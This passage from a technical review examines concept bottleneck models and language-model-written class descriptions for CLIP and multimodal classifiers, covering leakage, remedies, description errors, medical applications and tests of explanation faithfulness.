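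Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoided that problem by using computer-drawn robots whose true features they knew. Models had to sort the robots into two types by their body parts. Label-free CBM, trained on concept labels from CLIP, was right 71.9% of the time. Correcting one concept per robot lowered its accuracy to 60.8%, and allowing corrections to every concept lowered it to 53.6%, close to guessing.

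Skirzyński and colleagues then rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although no concept had changed from present to absent or the reverse. They conclude that the model relied on information in the exact scores, which any correction erases. Part of the drop could also be because the final layer was not trained on such extreme values. The CIFAR-10 experiment limits this effect by replacing each score with the average score of training pictures that have the same label, and accuracy fell there too.

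### What the remedies cost

Researchers have proposed four main remedies for leakage. The table shows accuracy before and after each one, but the rows come from different experiments, so they are not comparable with each other.

| Remedy | Comparison | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer concepts per class | Label-free CBM on ImageNet, average for NEC 5 to 30 → NEC 5 | 62.24 → 52.88 |
| Yes-or-no concepts | Label-free CBM → hard model, CIFAR-100 | 64.8 → 62.0 |
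| Hierarchy of classes | LaBo → Concept Flow Model, CUB | 65.13 → 65.68 |
| Annotation without the class label | VLG-CBM → version that checks all pictures, CUB | near 76.67 → 69.12 |

Yes-or-no concepts reduce accuracy only slightly when every training picture has concept labels. The latent-class model also uses yes-or-no values, but it learns which concepts tend to occur together. It reached 65.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly above Label-free CBM. When only a tenth of the pictures had concept labels, the hard model's accuracy fell to 53.7%, while Label-free CBM reached 62.7%.

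Yes-or-no values limit how much information a single concept can carry, but they don't guarantee that the concept matches its name. Seven yes-or-no values have 128 possible combinations, enough to give each of 100 classes its own code. These values also don't prevent VLG-CBM's problem, since a "yes" to "bird pizza" is enough to identify a cardinal.

Wang and Paschke split one large decision into several smaller ones by grouping classes whose pictures have similar CLIP vectors into a tree. Each branching point has its own concepts and trained weights. A picture of a cat might first go to "animal" rather than "vehicle", then to "domesticated", then to "cat". The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, apart from a learned correction. In their example, an ordinary bottleneck model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify a cat, whereas the tree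 used vehicle concepts only at branches that a cat was unlikely to reach.

With the same total number of concepts, the tree was about as accurate as LaBo on all five datasets. On CUB, a bird dataset, it used 109 concepts per class instead of 358. Accuracy with random phrases fell from 89.20% to 76.46% on CIFAR-10, but only from 52.23% to 47.08% on CUB. Both the tree and LaBo were still about six points less accurate on CUB than a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors.

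The tree reduces leakage by limiting the number of concepts at each branching point. Wang and Paschke argue that random concepts can separate the classes at every branching point only if each point has roughly as many concepts as the image vector has coordinates. When they gave each of four branching points as many random phrases as the ordinary model had in total, the tree's accuracy rose nearly to that model's. Adding concepts to improve accuracy can therefore bring the leakage back.

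Wang and Paschke report the relative gain in accuracy from using real concepts instead of random ones. On CIFAR-10, this gain was 19.78% for the tree and 1.94% for LaBo. Nearly all of that difference comes from the tree's lower accuracy with random concepts, since its accuracy with real ones was only 0.66 points higher than LaBo's. Reporting both accuracies would make this clear.

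## Errors in descriptions written by language models

A language model that writes descriptions for a zero-shot classifier usually receives only the class name, which does not show what the photographs look like or which other classes the classifier has to rule out. The people who labelled the CUB bird photographs also made mistakes, but they could check each attribute against the picture.

Researchers still commonly give the language model only the class name when asking for a description. *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), a paper on adding new classes to a CLIP-based classifier over time, asks GPT-5.4 for the key visual features of each class in this way. With these descriptions, the classifier did about as well overall as with a fixed prompt containing the class name, and better on several datasets.

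### Properties that a photograph cannot show

Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 for features that help to recognise a class in a photo, but its list for "jackfruit" included taste and smell. They call such cases occasional and give no count. *Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts* (Ye, Gowda and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models often produce phrases like "cunning behavior" and "distinct vocalization" even when the prompt explicitly asks for visual properties.

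CLIP scores these phrases like any others, so a chart can contain a bar for smell. The bar may be long if CLIP associates words about sweet smells with pictures of fruit, even though CLIP cannot detect smells.

Other properties are visible in principle but rarely appear in a dataset's images. In *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o about aircraft and car models. Some of its descriptions covered seating and engines, which few of the photographs show. The researchers think this is why descriptions improved accuracy less on the aircraft and car datasets than on others.

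### The wrong sense of a word

For the scooter class "Vespa", GPT-3 described a wasp, because "vespa" is the Italian word for wasp. Changing the name to "Vespa scooter" fixed the error. Lee and colleagues found that a language model similarly misinterpreted "banded", a class in a dataset of textures, as a kind of snake. GPT-4o produced no descriptions for some ambiguous names.

If the language model describes the wrong sense of a class name, the whole list of descriptions can be wrong, but the prediction may still be right because every prompt also contains the class name. For example, a scooter could be labelled correctly but shown with a chart describing a wasp's body.

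CLIP can also respond to a correct description in unintended ways. Menon and Vondrick found that "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" matched *stock* photos of jaguars especially well. The ten best matches for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" included two Chow Chows, possibly because the Chinese name of the breed contains the word for lion. An editor who only reads the descriptions cannot catch these errors.

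### Features shared by rival classes

A description can correctly name a visible feature and still not help identify the class. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the CUB birds, CLIP's first choice was right for 51.36% of images, and the right species was among its top five for 83.48%. In about two thirds of its errors, CLIP ranked the right species second to fifth. Useful descriptions would separate the species in that top five, but a language model that receives one name at a time has no information about which species those are, and it tends to list features that they share.

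### Descriptions that exclude each other

A list may also cover several varieties of a class. For example, a list for dumplings could contain both "steamed" and "fried", although most plates of dumplings fit only one of them. Suppose a picture of steamed dumplings scores 0.30 for "steamed" and 0.26 for "fried". The average is 0.28, so including "fried" lowers the class's score by 0.02. The chart would also show "fried" as one of the reasons for the label.

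Listing the alternatives in one description avoids the contradiction but makes the description vague. GPT-3's sample list for a lemur includes "black, grey, white, brown, or red-brown", which fits most mammals. Separate lists for each variety, like the five that Menon and Vondrick used for weddings, keep the descriptions specific, but someone has to know which varieties exist.

### Typical appearance and cultural defaults

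Gare and colleagues point out that a language model describes strawberries as red and ripe, but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless line drawing. They write that these words count against the correct class for every strawberry image in the dataset.

"Red" is a false explanation for classifying a sketch that contains no red as a strawberry, but it lowers accuracy on strawberries only if the descriptions of rival classes lose less of their score. The sketches of other classes in ImageNet-Sketch have no colour either, so their colour descriptions should also score poorly. With class names in the prompts, GPT-3's descriptions raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 31.58% to 33.75%, but lowered it from 58.10% to 57.32% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The gain on sketches could come from prompt ensembling, so it does not show that the colour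 words are harmless.

GPT-3's descriptions also contain cultural defaults, such as the tuxedo in its descriptions of weddings. Menon and Vondrick warn that combining two biased models, GPT-3 and CLIP, can compound the bias. A written list at least lets a reader see the tuxedo and question it, whereas the things CLIP itself associates with the word "wedding" are hidden in its vectors.

### False statements

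Pham and colleagues made the most detailed count of false descriptions. They checked GPT-4's phrases about 20 bird species and found errors in 45% of the phrases, with at least one error for every species. The error rate was lowest for legs (20%) and beaks (30%) and highest for backs and wings (60% each). They suggest that GPT-4 had trouble distinguishing the back from the wings.

These were CUB species, most of which are well-documented North American birds, so descriptions of rarer species may be less accurate. *Fully automatic extraction of morphological traits from the Web* (2024), a study of plant descriptions, warns that language models are unreliable for the many species that people rarely write about.

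Language models also write false descriptions of common classes. *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) gives a generated list for "hen" that includes "featherless head" and "webbed red-orange legs". Hens have feathers on their heads, and their feet are not webbed.

That study also tested whether a classifier could detect images that belonged to none of its classes. Adding generated descriptions improved ordinary classification on all five datasets but made this detection worse on four of them. The study attributes the decline to false descriptions, but true descriptions that are vague could have the same effect. For example, "round body shape", also on the hen list, fits many things that are not hens.

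No comparable error count seems to exist for language models from 2025 and 2026. These models probably make fewer false statements about birds than GPT-4 did. But however much general knowledge a model has, it cannot infer from the word "strawberry" alone that the pictures are drawings.

### Descriptions that CLIP prefers

Classification accuracy may not reveal errors in descriptions. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, compared eight combinations of language models and prompts, and accuracy on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16 ranged only from 67.93% to 68.56%. They treat accuracy as a sign of relevance and conclude that the GPT-3.5 descriptions they used are reliable. The narrow range could equally mean that accuracy is a poor measure of description quality, especially since random strings do about as well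 as real descriptions.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues took a more direct approach with EX2, the method mentioned earlier that trains a language model to write texts a VLM prefers. They start with Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and ask it 25 questions about each class. Reinforcement learning then adjusts Mistral to increase the reward for each text $d$ about class $c$:

$$R(d) = \frac{\alpha}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\cos\big(v(x),t(d)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

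Here $X_c$ is a set of pictures of the class, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The KL term measures how far Mistral has moved from its original version, and penalising this movement helps keep the texts meaningful. The reward doesn't depend on whether a text is true or describes anything visible.

The researchers analysed only the 33 of the 42 runs in which the texts beat the standard templates. They used ChatGPT to check whether each text contained information about the class and whether any of that information concerned appearance. On a sample of 2,100 texts, its answers matched theirs 86.3% of the time on the first question and 88.1% on the second.

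For CLIP on flowers, 45% of the texts contained no information about the class, and 64% of the rest contained nothing about its appearance, so only about one text in five mentioned how the flower looks.

| Texts used with CLIP on flowers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 80 standard templates | 63.31 |
| Informative, visual | 66.92 |
| Uninformative | 72.19 |
| Informative, non-visual | 73.54 |

The non-visual texts may do well partly because they contain extra names. One gives the lenten rose's scientific name, "Helleborus spp.", and calls the plant a perennial native to Europe. The second name could help CLIP recognise the flower without any information about petals or leaves. All these texts also contain the ordinary class name, so the table does not show that CLIP could recognise a lenten rose from a description of its native region alone.

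Other VLMs gave similar results. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues could compare visual with non-visual texts in 15 runs. The non-visual texts alone considerably outperformed the templates in 11 runs, and the visual texts beat the non-visual ones by more than a percentage point in only four.

The texts also depended on the VLM. With SigLIP, a VLM from Google, Mistral at first described a Chihuahua's size and ears, but by the end of training it was writing about a photo of "my Chihuahua dog Huey", who had died. With CLIP, it kept describing the breed. Reinforcement learning can be unstable, so a single text is weak evidence of what kind of text works best with a VLM. The accuracy tests are stronger evidence because they measure the effect of many texts together.

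### Why accuracy can reward bad explanations

A developer with both visual and non-visual descriptions of each flower might keep whichever set gives higher accuracy. With the EX2 texts for CLIP, that would be the non-visual set, by 6.6 percentage points. The chart for a lenten rose might then give "native to Europe" as a reason for the label, which a user cannot check against the photograph.

A classifier's accuracy depends only on where the descriptions put the class vectors. A description can therefore improve accuracy even when it names a property that is false or can't be seen in images, and adding a true property can reduce accuracy.

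The phrase "native to Europe" might still be a faithful explanation if it raised the score. If the developer hid the phrase from the chart but left it in the classifier, the chart would look more sensible but omit part of what produced the prediction. To improve the explanation without making it less faithful, the developer has to remove the phrase from the classifier too and accept any loss of accuracy.

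### Filters for visual content

The simplest filter is an instruction in the prompt. *CATALOG* (2024), a paper on recognising animals in camera-trap photographs, instructs the language model to give only details visible in a photograph and to leave out sound and smell. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) starts with Wikipedia articles and keeps only the sentences with visually relevant information. These filters should remove the smell of jackfruit, but they would not remove a false statement about the colour of a bird's belly, because colour is visual.

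Ye and colleagues filter phrases by how they are spread over the classes. They ask a language model for 100 short visual concepts at a time, because asking for too many at once produced more false or irrelevant ones. They then group similar phrases and count how often each group $q$ occurs in the answers for each class $y$. A formula turns these counts into probabilities $p(y \mid q)$, and the *concept entropy* is

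$$H(q) = -\sum_y p(y\mid q)\log p(y\mid q)$$

The method keeps groups of phrases that score well on two measures. The first is entropy, which is high when many classes share the phrases. The second is the $k$-th largest class probability, which is high when the phrases point to a small number of classes. With four classes and $k=2$, the second measure is 0.25 for phrases that always occur for all four classes, 0.37 for two classes and 0.17 for one.

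Filtering phrases by how many classes they occur for removes ones like "furry" when they fit every class. But the filter uses only the generated text, so it cannot test whether a phrase is true or visible. "Distinct vocalization" could pass if it occurred for the right number of classes. Ye and colleagues give "long neck" as an example of an ideal concept because it applies to both giraffes and zebras, although their necks look very different.

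### Comparative descriptions

Lee and colleagues address shared features by asking GPT-4o which features distinguish a class in a photo from each of 5 to 20 classes with similar names. They find these classes using CLIP's text vectors. The comparison also helps with ambiguous class names. For example, comparing "banded" with another texture makes it clear that "banded" does not refer to a snake.

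Without class names, the comparative descriptions raised mean accuracy over 13 datasets from 23.74% to 34.67%, and accuracy on birds from 4.45% to 18.62%. With class names, mean accuracy rose only from 59.05% to 59.97%.

Part of the gain comes from having more descriptions, because each comparison adds its own. When Lee and colleagues limited both methods to five randomly chosen descriptions per class, the gain when class names were included shrank from 0.92 points to 0.35. They did not report a similar check without class names. Comparative questions also don't always produce good lists. Ma and colleagues found that Llama 3's answers to similar questions identified very few birds when class names were left out.

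### Selection by images

Labelled pictures can help remove descriptions that do not fit the dataset. Lee and colleagues average the vectors of a few pictures of each class and keep the descriptions closest to that average. This raised mean accuracy with comparative descriptions from 59.97% to 62.37%. Using only one picture per class raised it to 60.88%.

However, this filter, like EX2, can select a false or non-visual phrase that CLIP scores highly. It compares each text with the average image vector, which ranks texts in the same order as their average similarity to the individual images, which EX2 rewards. Because the filter chooses from a fixed list, it cannot add new text such as a story about a dead Chihuahua. It also keeps near-duplicates, such as "short, rounded ear" and "small, rounded ears".

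Gare and colleagues propose solving the strawberry problem by using images to select phrases. When they score phrases against the sketches, they get "heart-shaped" and "dotted", which fit the drawings. But in their accuracy tests, they chose phrases using ImageNet photographs and then reused them on the sketches, so the tests don't show whether choosing phrases using sketches improves accuracy on sketches. With class names included, five phrases per class chosen using photographs were slightly less accurate on the sketches than GPT-3's descriptions (33.12% against 33.75%).

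Language models can also write the descriptions from pictures. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas, 2025) used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a language model that accepts images, to describe each of ten pictures per class. A second language model merged the ten descriptions into one. In the tests, a smaller Qwen model chose the class description that best fitted each new picture.

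| Accuracy (%) | Existing descriptions, no names | New descriptions, no names | Existing descriptions, with names | New descriptions, with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 22.30 | 30.60 | 50.10 | 53.00 |
| Dogs | 14.50 | 21.50 | 44.00 | 46.17 |
| Cars | 42.55 | 41.63 | 65.20 | 65.92 |
| Aircraft | 14.86 | 17.71 | 51.71 | 52.86 |
| Dishes | 50.69 | 63.76 | 36.83 | 67.13 |

The new descriptions usually did better, but their 30-point gain on dishes with names included is suspicious. Adding names to the existing descriptions lowered accuracy on dishes by 14 points, which suggests a problem with the format or the test. The same family of models both wrote and judged the new descriptions, which may have given those descriptions an advantage.

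The new descriptions also contain errors. The old text for the red-winged blackbird mentions "red shoulder patches", while the new text mentions a "bright orange and yellow patch". Atabuzzaman and colleagues present the new text as more precise, but the bird's patch is red with a yellow edge. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) also warns that smaller multimodal models invent traits, especially when the image region is noisy or shows mostly background. To reduce such errors, its method keeps only traits that recur in many pictures of a species, and experts rate the results. This filter would remove a colour that appears in one badly lit photograph, but not an error that the model makes every time.

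### Expert review

Experts can catch false statements that filters and accuracy tests miss, but checking takes time. Pham and colleagues considered it too expensive to correct all their descriptions, which cover about 11,000 bird species. For 183 species, they gave GPT-4 the text of a birdwatching website and asked it to revise its own phrases. They told it to use its own knowledge for body parts the website did not cover, which could bring back the original kind of error.

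*Fully automatic extraction of morphological traits from the Web* also gives the language model a text about the species, but lets the model answer that the text doesn't contain the requested information, which is safer. An expert can then fill the resulting gaps in the table of traits without checking every entry.

### Clinicians' descriptions in medicine

Medical researchers also use language models to avoid the cost of experts. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) gets its concepts by asking GPT-3 three questions about each class. One is about things commonly seen *around* the class, so the answers may include surroundings as well as signs of disease. The survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) warns that generated concepts can be hallucinated, poorly supported by the image or clinically inappropriate.

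In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) compared a vocabulary of 14 general adjectives generated by ChatGPT, such as "smooth" and "coarse", with clinical knowledge. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and approximated its weights with a weighted sum of the 14 word vectors.

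Most of the weights made clinical sense. For example, "coarse" pointed towards cancer, and "smooth" and "round" pointed away from it. But "asymmetric" also pointed away from cancer, although asymmetric lesions are more likely to be malignant. The cosine between the classifier and its least-squares approximation was only 0.10, which means the words account for about 1% of the squared length of the classifier's weight vector, so even the sensible weights explain very little about how the classifier works.

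Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, tested concepts chosen with radiologists. Their chest X-ray model, XpertXAI, found the relevant concepts with 77% precision and 88% recall, compared with 60% and 85% for XCBs, a model that learns its concepts automatically from radiology reports. This comparison gave XpertXAI an advantage, because a radiologist had chosen the concepts that counted as correct and XpertXAI had trained on them. A radiologist who scored explanations for 60 X-rays also preferred XpertXAI's. The study did not test descriptions written by a language model, because XCBs' concepts also came from doctors.

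*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* tested CLIP on skin lesions without task-specific training, and CLIP mostly predicted the benign class. ExpLICD, a model that uses written diagnostic criteria, was among the most accurate. But ExpLICD and MONET, the other leading model, had both been trained on images of skin lesions, so the written criteria may not explain why ExpLICD did better than CLIP.

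None of these four studies tests the same classifier with both clinician-written and generated descriptions. A fair comparison would use lists of the same length and format, with and without the disease names. Clinicians who wrote neither list would then check both for false statements and for signs that the images cannot show.

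## Multimodal language models that classify and explain in words

Most of the evidence so far comes from CLIP and similar models, which output a similarity score for each text. A multimodal language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, takes images and text as input and answers in text. A developer can put all the class descriptions into one prompt and ask which one fits the image. Alternatively, the developer can ask a yes-or-no question about each concept, such as "Does the bird have a red crown?", and combine the answers with a fixed rule.

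### All the descriptions in one prompt

Pham and colleagues compared their classifier, PEEB, with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. For each CUB photograph, they gave GPT-4V a single prompt with the photograph and GPT-4's phrases about 12 body parts for all 200 species, and asked it to select the species. GPT-4V was right 69.40% of the time, compared with 64.33% for PEEB. They take this as a sign that the phrases, despite their errors, help to tell species apart. But GPT-4V also received the species names, so it may have recognised the birds without using the 2,400 phrases. Only a score from the names alone could rule that out.

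Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured how much the names contribute in two later models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, the second of which generates a chain of reasoning before it answers. They gave each model all the class descriptions at once.

| Accuracy (%) | Birds | Dogs | Cars | Aircraft | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with names | 70.50 | 74.17 | 80.10 | 77.14 | 90.10 |
| GPT-4o, without names | 35.00 | 50.00 | 50.51 | 27.14 | 80.20 |
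| o4-mini, with names | 67.20 | 71.67 | 83.16 | 77.14 | 91.09 |
| o4-mini, without names | 48.50 | 58.33 | 64.29 | 40.00 | 89.11 |

Removing the class names halved GPT-4o's accuracy on birds, whereas Menon and Vondrick's classifier lost about nine tenths of its accuracy in a similar test. Some of that difference may come from the descriptions, which a multimodal model wrote from labelled pictures of each class.

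A name-free test is also less conclusive for these models than for CLIP. A model like o4-mini can recognise a cardinal, recall what cardinals look like, and use that knowledge to pick the right description without checking the crest or the beak in the photograph.

Swapping the descriptions, as was done with CLIP, would help show whether a model relies on class names. If the prompt pairs the name "cardinal" with the description of a blue jay, a model that still labels photographs of cardinals "cardinal" is using the name. If the prompt contains only descriptions, a researcher could recolour the cardinal in a photograph green and add a description of a green crested bird to the list. A model that compares the descriptions with the picture should choose the new one. No published study seems to have run either test on multimodal language models.

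A low score with a single prompt can also reflect the length of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, identified 15.20% of the birds when one prompt contained all 200 named descriptions. It identified 53.00% when Atabuzzaman and colleagues gave it five descriptions at a time, keeping the one it chose and adding four new ones each round. With 200 species this takes 50 rounds, and the model has to choose the right description in every round once it appears.

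### Reasons in generated text

A multimodal language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the prompt and the text so far. If the label comes first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced it. If the reasons come first, they can influence the label, but the label also depends on the image, so the model may choose it because of something the reasons leave out. Menon and Vondrick's formula at least guarantees that every bar contributes to the class score, whereas nothing guarantees that a generated reason contributed to the model's choice.

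*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested how the kind of explanation requested affects accuracy in few-shot rather than zero-shot classification. Each prompt showed one or five labelled pictures per class, for two to four classes, followed by a new picture to classify. The pictures came from datasets of everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets.

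Four models classified pictures under five conditions. In the first they gave only the label, in the second they added a short prose explanation, and in the third they listed the visual features that supported the label. In the fourth they also wrote if-then rules based on the labelled pictures and stated which rule the new picture satisfied. In the fifth they wrote axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining classes by their properties. Another language model then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, three of which appear here.

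| Explanation requested | Accuracy (%) | Mentions the main visible concepts | Separates the class from the others | Logical coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | – | – | – |
| Prose | 93.6 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| Features | 93.1 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| Features and rules | 92.3 | 3.70 | 3.91 | 4.72 |
| Axioms | 90.1 | 2.31 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining and predicting together is harder than predicting alone. The average scores fit this conclusion, but most of the drop comes from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% without an explanation to 83.0% with axioms. The other three models averaged 93.3% without an explanation and 92.5% with axioms, and one of them, LLaMA 4 Scout, did slightly better with axioms. Asking for explanations in ordinary prose barely lowered scores.

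Rules scored highest for separating the class from competing classes, and only axioms were clearly worse, so explanation quality did not fall steadily. With axioms, the models often reproduced the format but included little about the picture.

These scores measure how plausible the explanations are. The judging model was given the picture, the candidate classes, the chosen label and the explanation, but no information about how the classifier reached the label. Researchers scored 192 of the explanations themselves, and their scores mostly agreed with the model's, but human raters can't tell how the classifier reached the label either.

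Explanations that separated the classes well tended to accompany correct labels, with a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 in the three simpler formats. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that a high score shows that the model found the distinguishing evidence. But part of the correlation probably results from the scoring method. When the label is wrong, the features cited for it are unlikely to separate it from the right class, so the judge has reason to give a low score whatever caused the mistake.

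### Editing the picture and asking again

A researcher can test a model's stated reason by changing the image feature it mentions and repeating the question. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* automates this test. A multimodal model answers a question about a picture and then explains its answer. A language model extracts the visual concepts from the explanation, and an image editor changes one of them in the picture. The multimodal model then answers and explains again, and a judging model checks whether the new answer and explanation each fit the edited picture.

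A model can reasonably give the same answer after a feature it cited is edited out of the image. If it identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights leaves enough evidence for "car". The new explanation fails only if it still cites the headlights. In one failure, the editor replaced the strings of a racket with a solid surface, and the model gave the same answer and again cited the strings.

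The test used 300 pictures with questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of six models, passed on both the answer and the explanation in 60% of tests, while the other five did so in 44% to 57%. When one concept in a picture was edited, Gemini's answers fitted the new picture 71% of the time and its explanations 61%, so it sometimes updated the answer but still cited evidence that was no longer there. The automatic judge seems reliable, since two people who scored 100 of the edits agreed on 88, and the judge matched them on 83 of those 88.

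The check on the edits is looser and accepts a picture in which up to 30% of the area outside the target has changed, so the model may sometimes change its answer because of something other than the cited feature.

Failing this test shows that the explanation or the answer does not match the picture. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model can describe the edited picture correctly while its answer depends on a feature it never mentions. The explanations in this test also came after the answers, so the explanations could not have produced the answers. The best evidence that a cited feature mattered is that changing the feature changes the answer, in a case where the answer should change.

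A model's written explanation can also be wrong about what would change its label. In an example from *CAuSE* (2025), a paper on explaining multimodal classifiers, a model labelled an image offensive and wrote that a certain change would make it inoffensive. After the change, the model still labelled it offensive. This single example does not show how common the problem is.

Newer models respond much better to image edits, at least in their answers. In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 687 pairs of pictures in which a small edit changes the correct answer to a fixed question. Most are computer-drawn puzzles about counts, positions, attributes or rules. Among pairs where a model got at least one picture right, GPT-4o gave the same answer to both pictures 50.6% of the time, compared with 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.8% for GPT-5.5.

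A model can change its answer when the picture changes and still be wrong. Kimi K2.6 repeated its answer in only 2.9% of such pairs but solved both pictures in 41.6% of all pairs. When Zhu and colleagues instead edited an irrelevant area of the same size, GPT-5-mini changed its answer 40% of the time, compared with 2% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer in 39.2% of pairs when the edited picture followed the original in the same conversation, but in only 6.8% when the two pictures came in separate conversations. Tests that check an explanation by editing the picture should therefore show the edited version in a new conversation. *VisualFLIP* does not examine the stated reasons, so its results do not show whether GPT-5.5's explanations have improved as much as its answers.

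### One question per concept

Asking the model about each concept separately produces a list of answers before there is a label. A user can check each answer against the photograph, correct any that are wrong, and see whether the label changes. If a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines the answers, the user can also calculate the label by hand.

In *Help Me Identify*, Sampat, Patel and colleagues (2024) built an early version from GPT-3 and models that answer questions about images. GPT-3 described the cardinal as "Bright red", "Long Pointed Beak" and "Black Eyes", and the program turned each phrase into a yes-or-no question. If at least two of the three answers were yes, it concluded that the picture showed a cardinal. This rule allows for one error, such as GPT-3's description of the beak, which is actually short and stout.

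| Accuracy on birds with BLIP (%) | |
|---|---|
| One question with the species name | 54.30 |
| One description | 70.98 |
| Three descriptions | 62.15 |
| Five descriptions | 60.54 |

The task was to say whether a named species was in the picture, so guessing would score 50%. Sampat and colleagues compare these results with 65.25% for Menon and Vondrick's method, but that method normally chooses among all 200 species, which is far harder. Their comparison on textures has the same problem, since it sets 96.12% on yes-or-no questions beside 58.90% for CuPL.

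Adding questions lowered accuracy, although a majority vote should help if the answers are reliable. Three answers that were each right 71% of the time, with independent errors, would give a correct majority about 80% of the time. When Sampat and colleagues asked GPT-3 for one description, it packed in several features, but when they asked for three, it gave shorter and evidently less informative phrases, such as "small", which it used for 34 species, and "white belly", which it used for 29.

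A false phrase could also change the result of the vote. For the vermilion flycatcher, accuracy fell from 97.33% with one description to 50.67% with three. The three included "white eye ring", which Sampat and colleagues call noisy. They could trace the drop to that phrase because each question had its own answer.

Checking the answers also showed that some correct labels were based on wrong answers. BLIP identified the scissor-tailed flycatcher correctly 60.67% of the time, but answered correctly about the bird's "bright colors" only 21.33% of the time.

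Choosing among all 200 species would take more than three yes-or-no questions per species, because three answers give each species a score from 0 to 3, and at least 50 species would share a score. Asking about PEEB's 12 phrases for every species would take 2,400 questions per picture, or fewer if some species shared phrases.

A language model, rather than a vote, can combine the answers. *CBVLM* (Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 multimodal models on skin, chest and eye images. The model first marks each clinical concept as present or absent, and a second prompt then lists its answers and asks for a diagnosis. The second step also receives the image, so the model can rely on the image and ignore the concept answers, although Patrício and colleagues describe the diagnosis as grounded in the concepts. The system therefore computes $f(x, g(x))$, where $x$ is the image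 and $g(x)$ is the list of concept answers, rather than the $f(g(x))$ of a true concept bottleneck model.

Their results on one set of skin lesions suggest that this may happen. The best version had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) of 85.35% for the diagnosis and 70.21% for the concepts. A standard bottleneck model was better at the concepts, with 75.68%, but worse at the diagnosis, with 74.01%. The multimodal model may have used the image directly or relied on the four similar training images in the prompt, which came with their diagnoses.

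Listing the concepts in the second prompt did improve diagnoses when there were no example images, but that prompt also contains a short explanation of each concept, which could help by itself. Replacing the concept answers with wrong ones would show how much the diagnosis depends on the answers.

*Chat-CBM* (2025) passes the predicted concepts and a list of candidate classes to a language model, which chooses the class. Users can correct the concepts in ordinary language, for example by adding that the bird has a forward-arching feather on its head, or by telling the model to ignore the bird's size. The concepts are easy to check, but the language model's explanation of its choice is again generated text.

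A model can also use its knowledge of the class to answer questions about concepts, as CLIP's scores for the edited birds suggested. Debole and colleagues gave LLaVA the class name, but leaving it out would not fully prevent this, because a model can still recognise the class from the picture.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5, which is no longer among the newest models, on images edited to contradict what is usual. On counting questions, GPT-5 gave the correct number for 15.1% of the edited images and the usual number for 84.5%, although it answered correctly for 93.2% of the originals. When asked whether something was present, it answered correctly for 57.7% of the edited images. A concept pipeline uses the same kinds of questions.

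Colour seems easier than counting. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), all the models tested were right more than 80% of the time when asked the colour of "this" object, even when an edit had given the object an unusual colour. The two studies used different models and images, but they suggest that a model is more likely to be right about the colour of a bird's crown than about how many long tail feathers it has.
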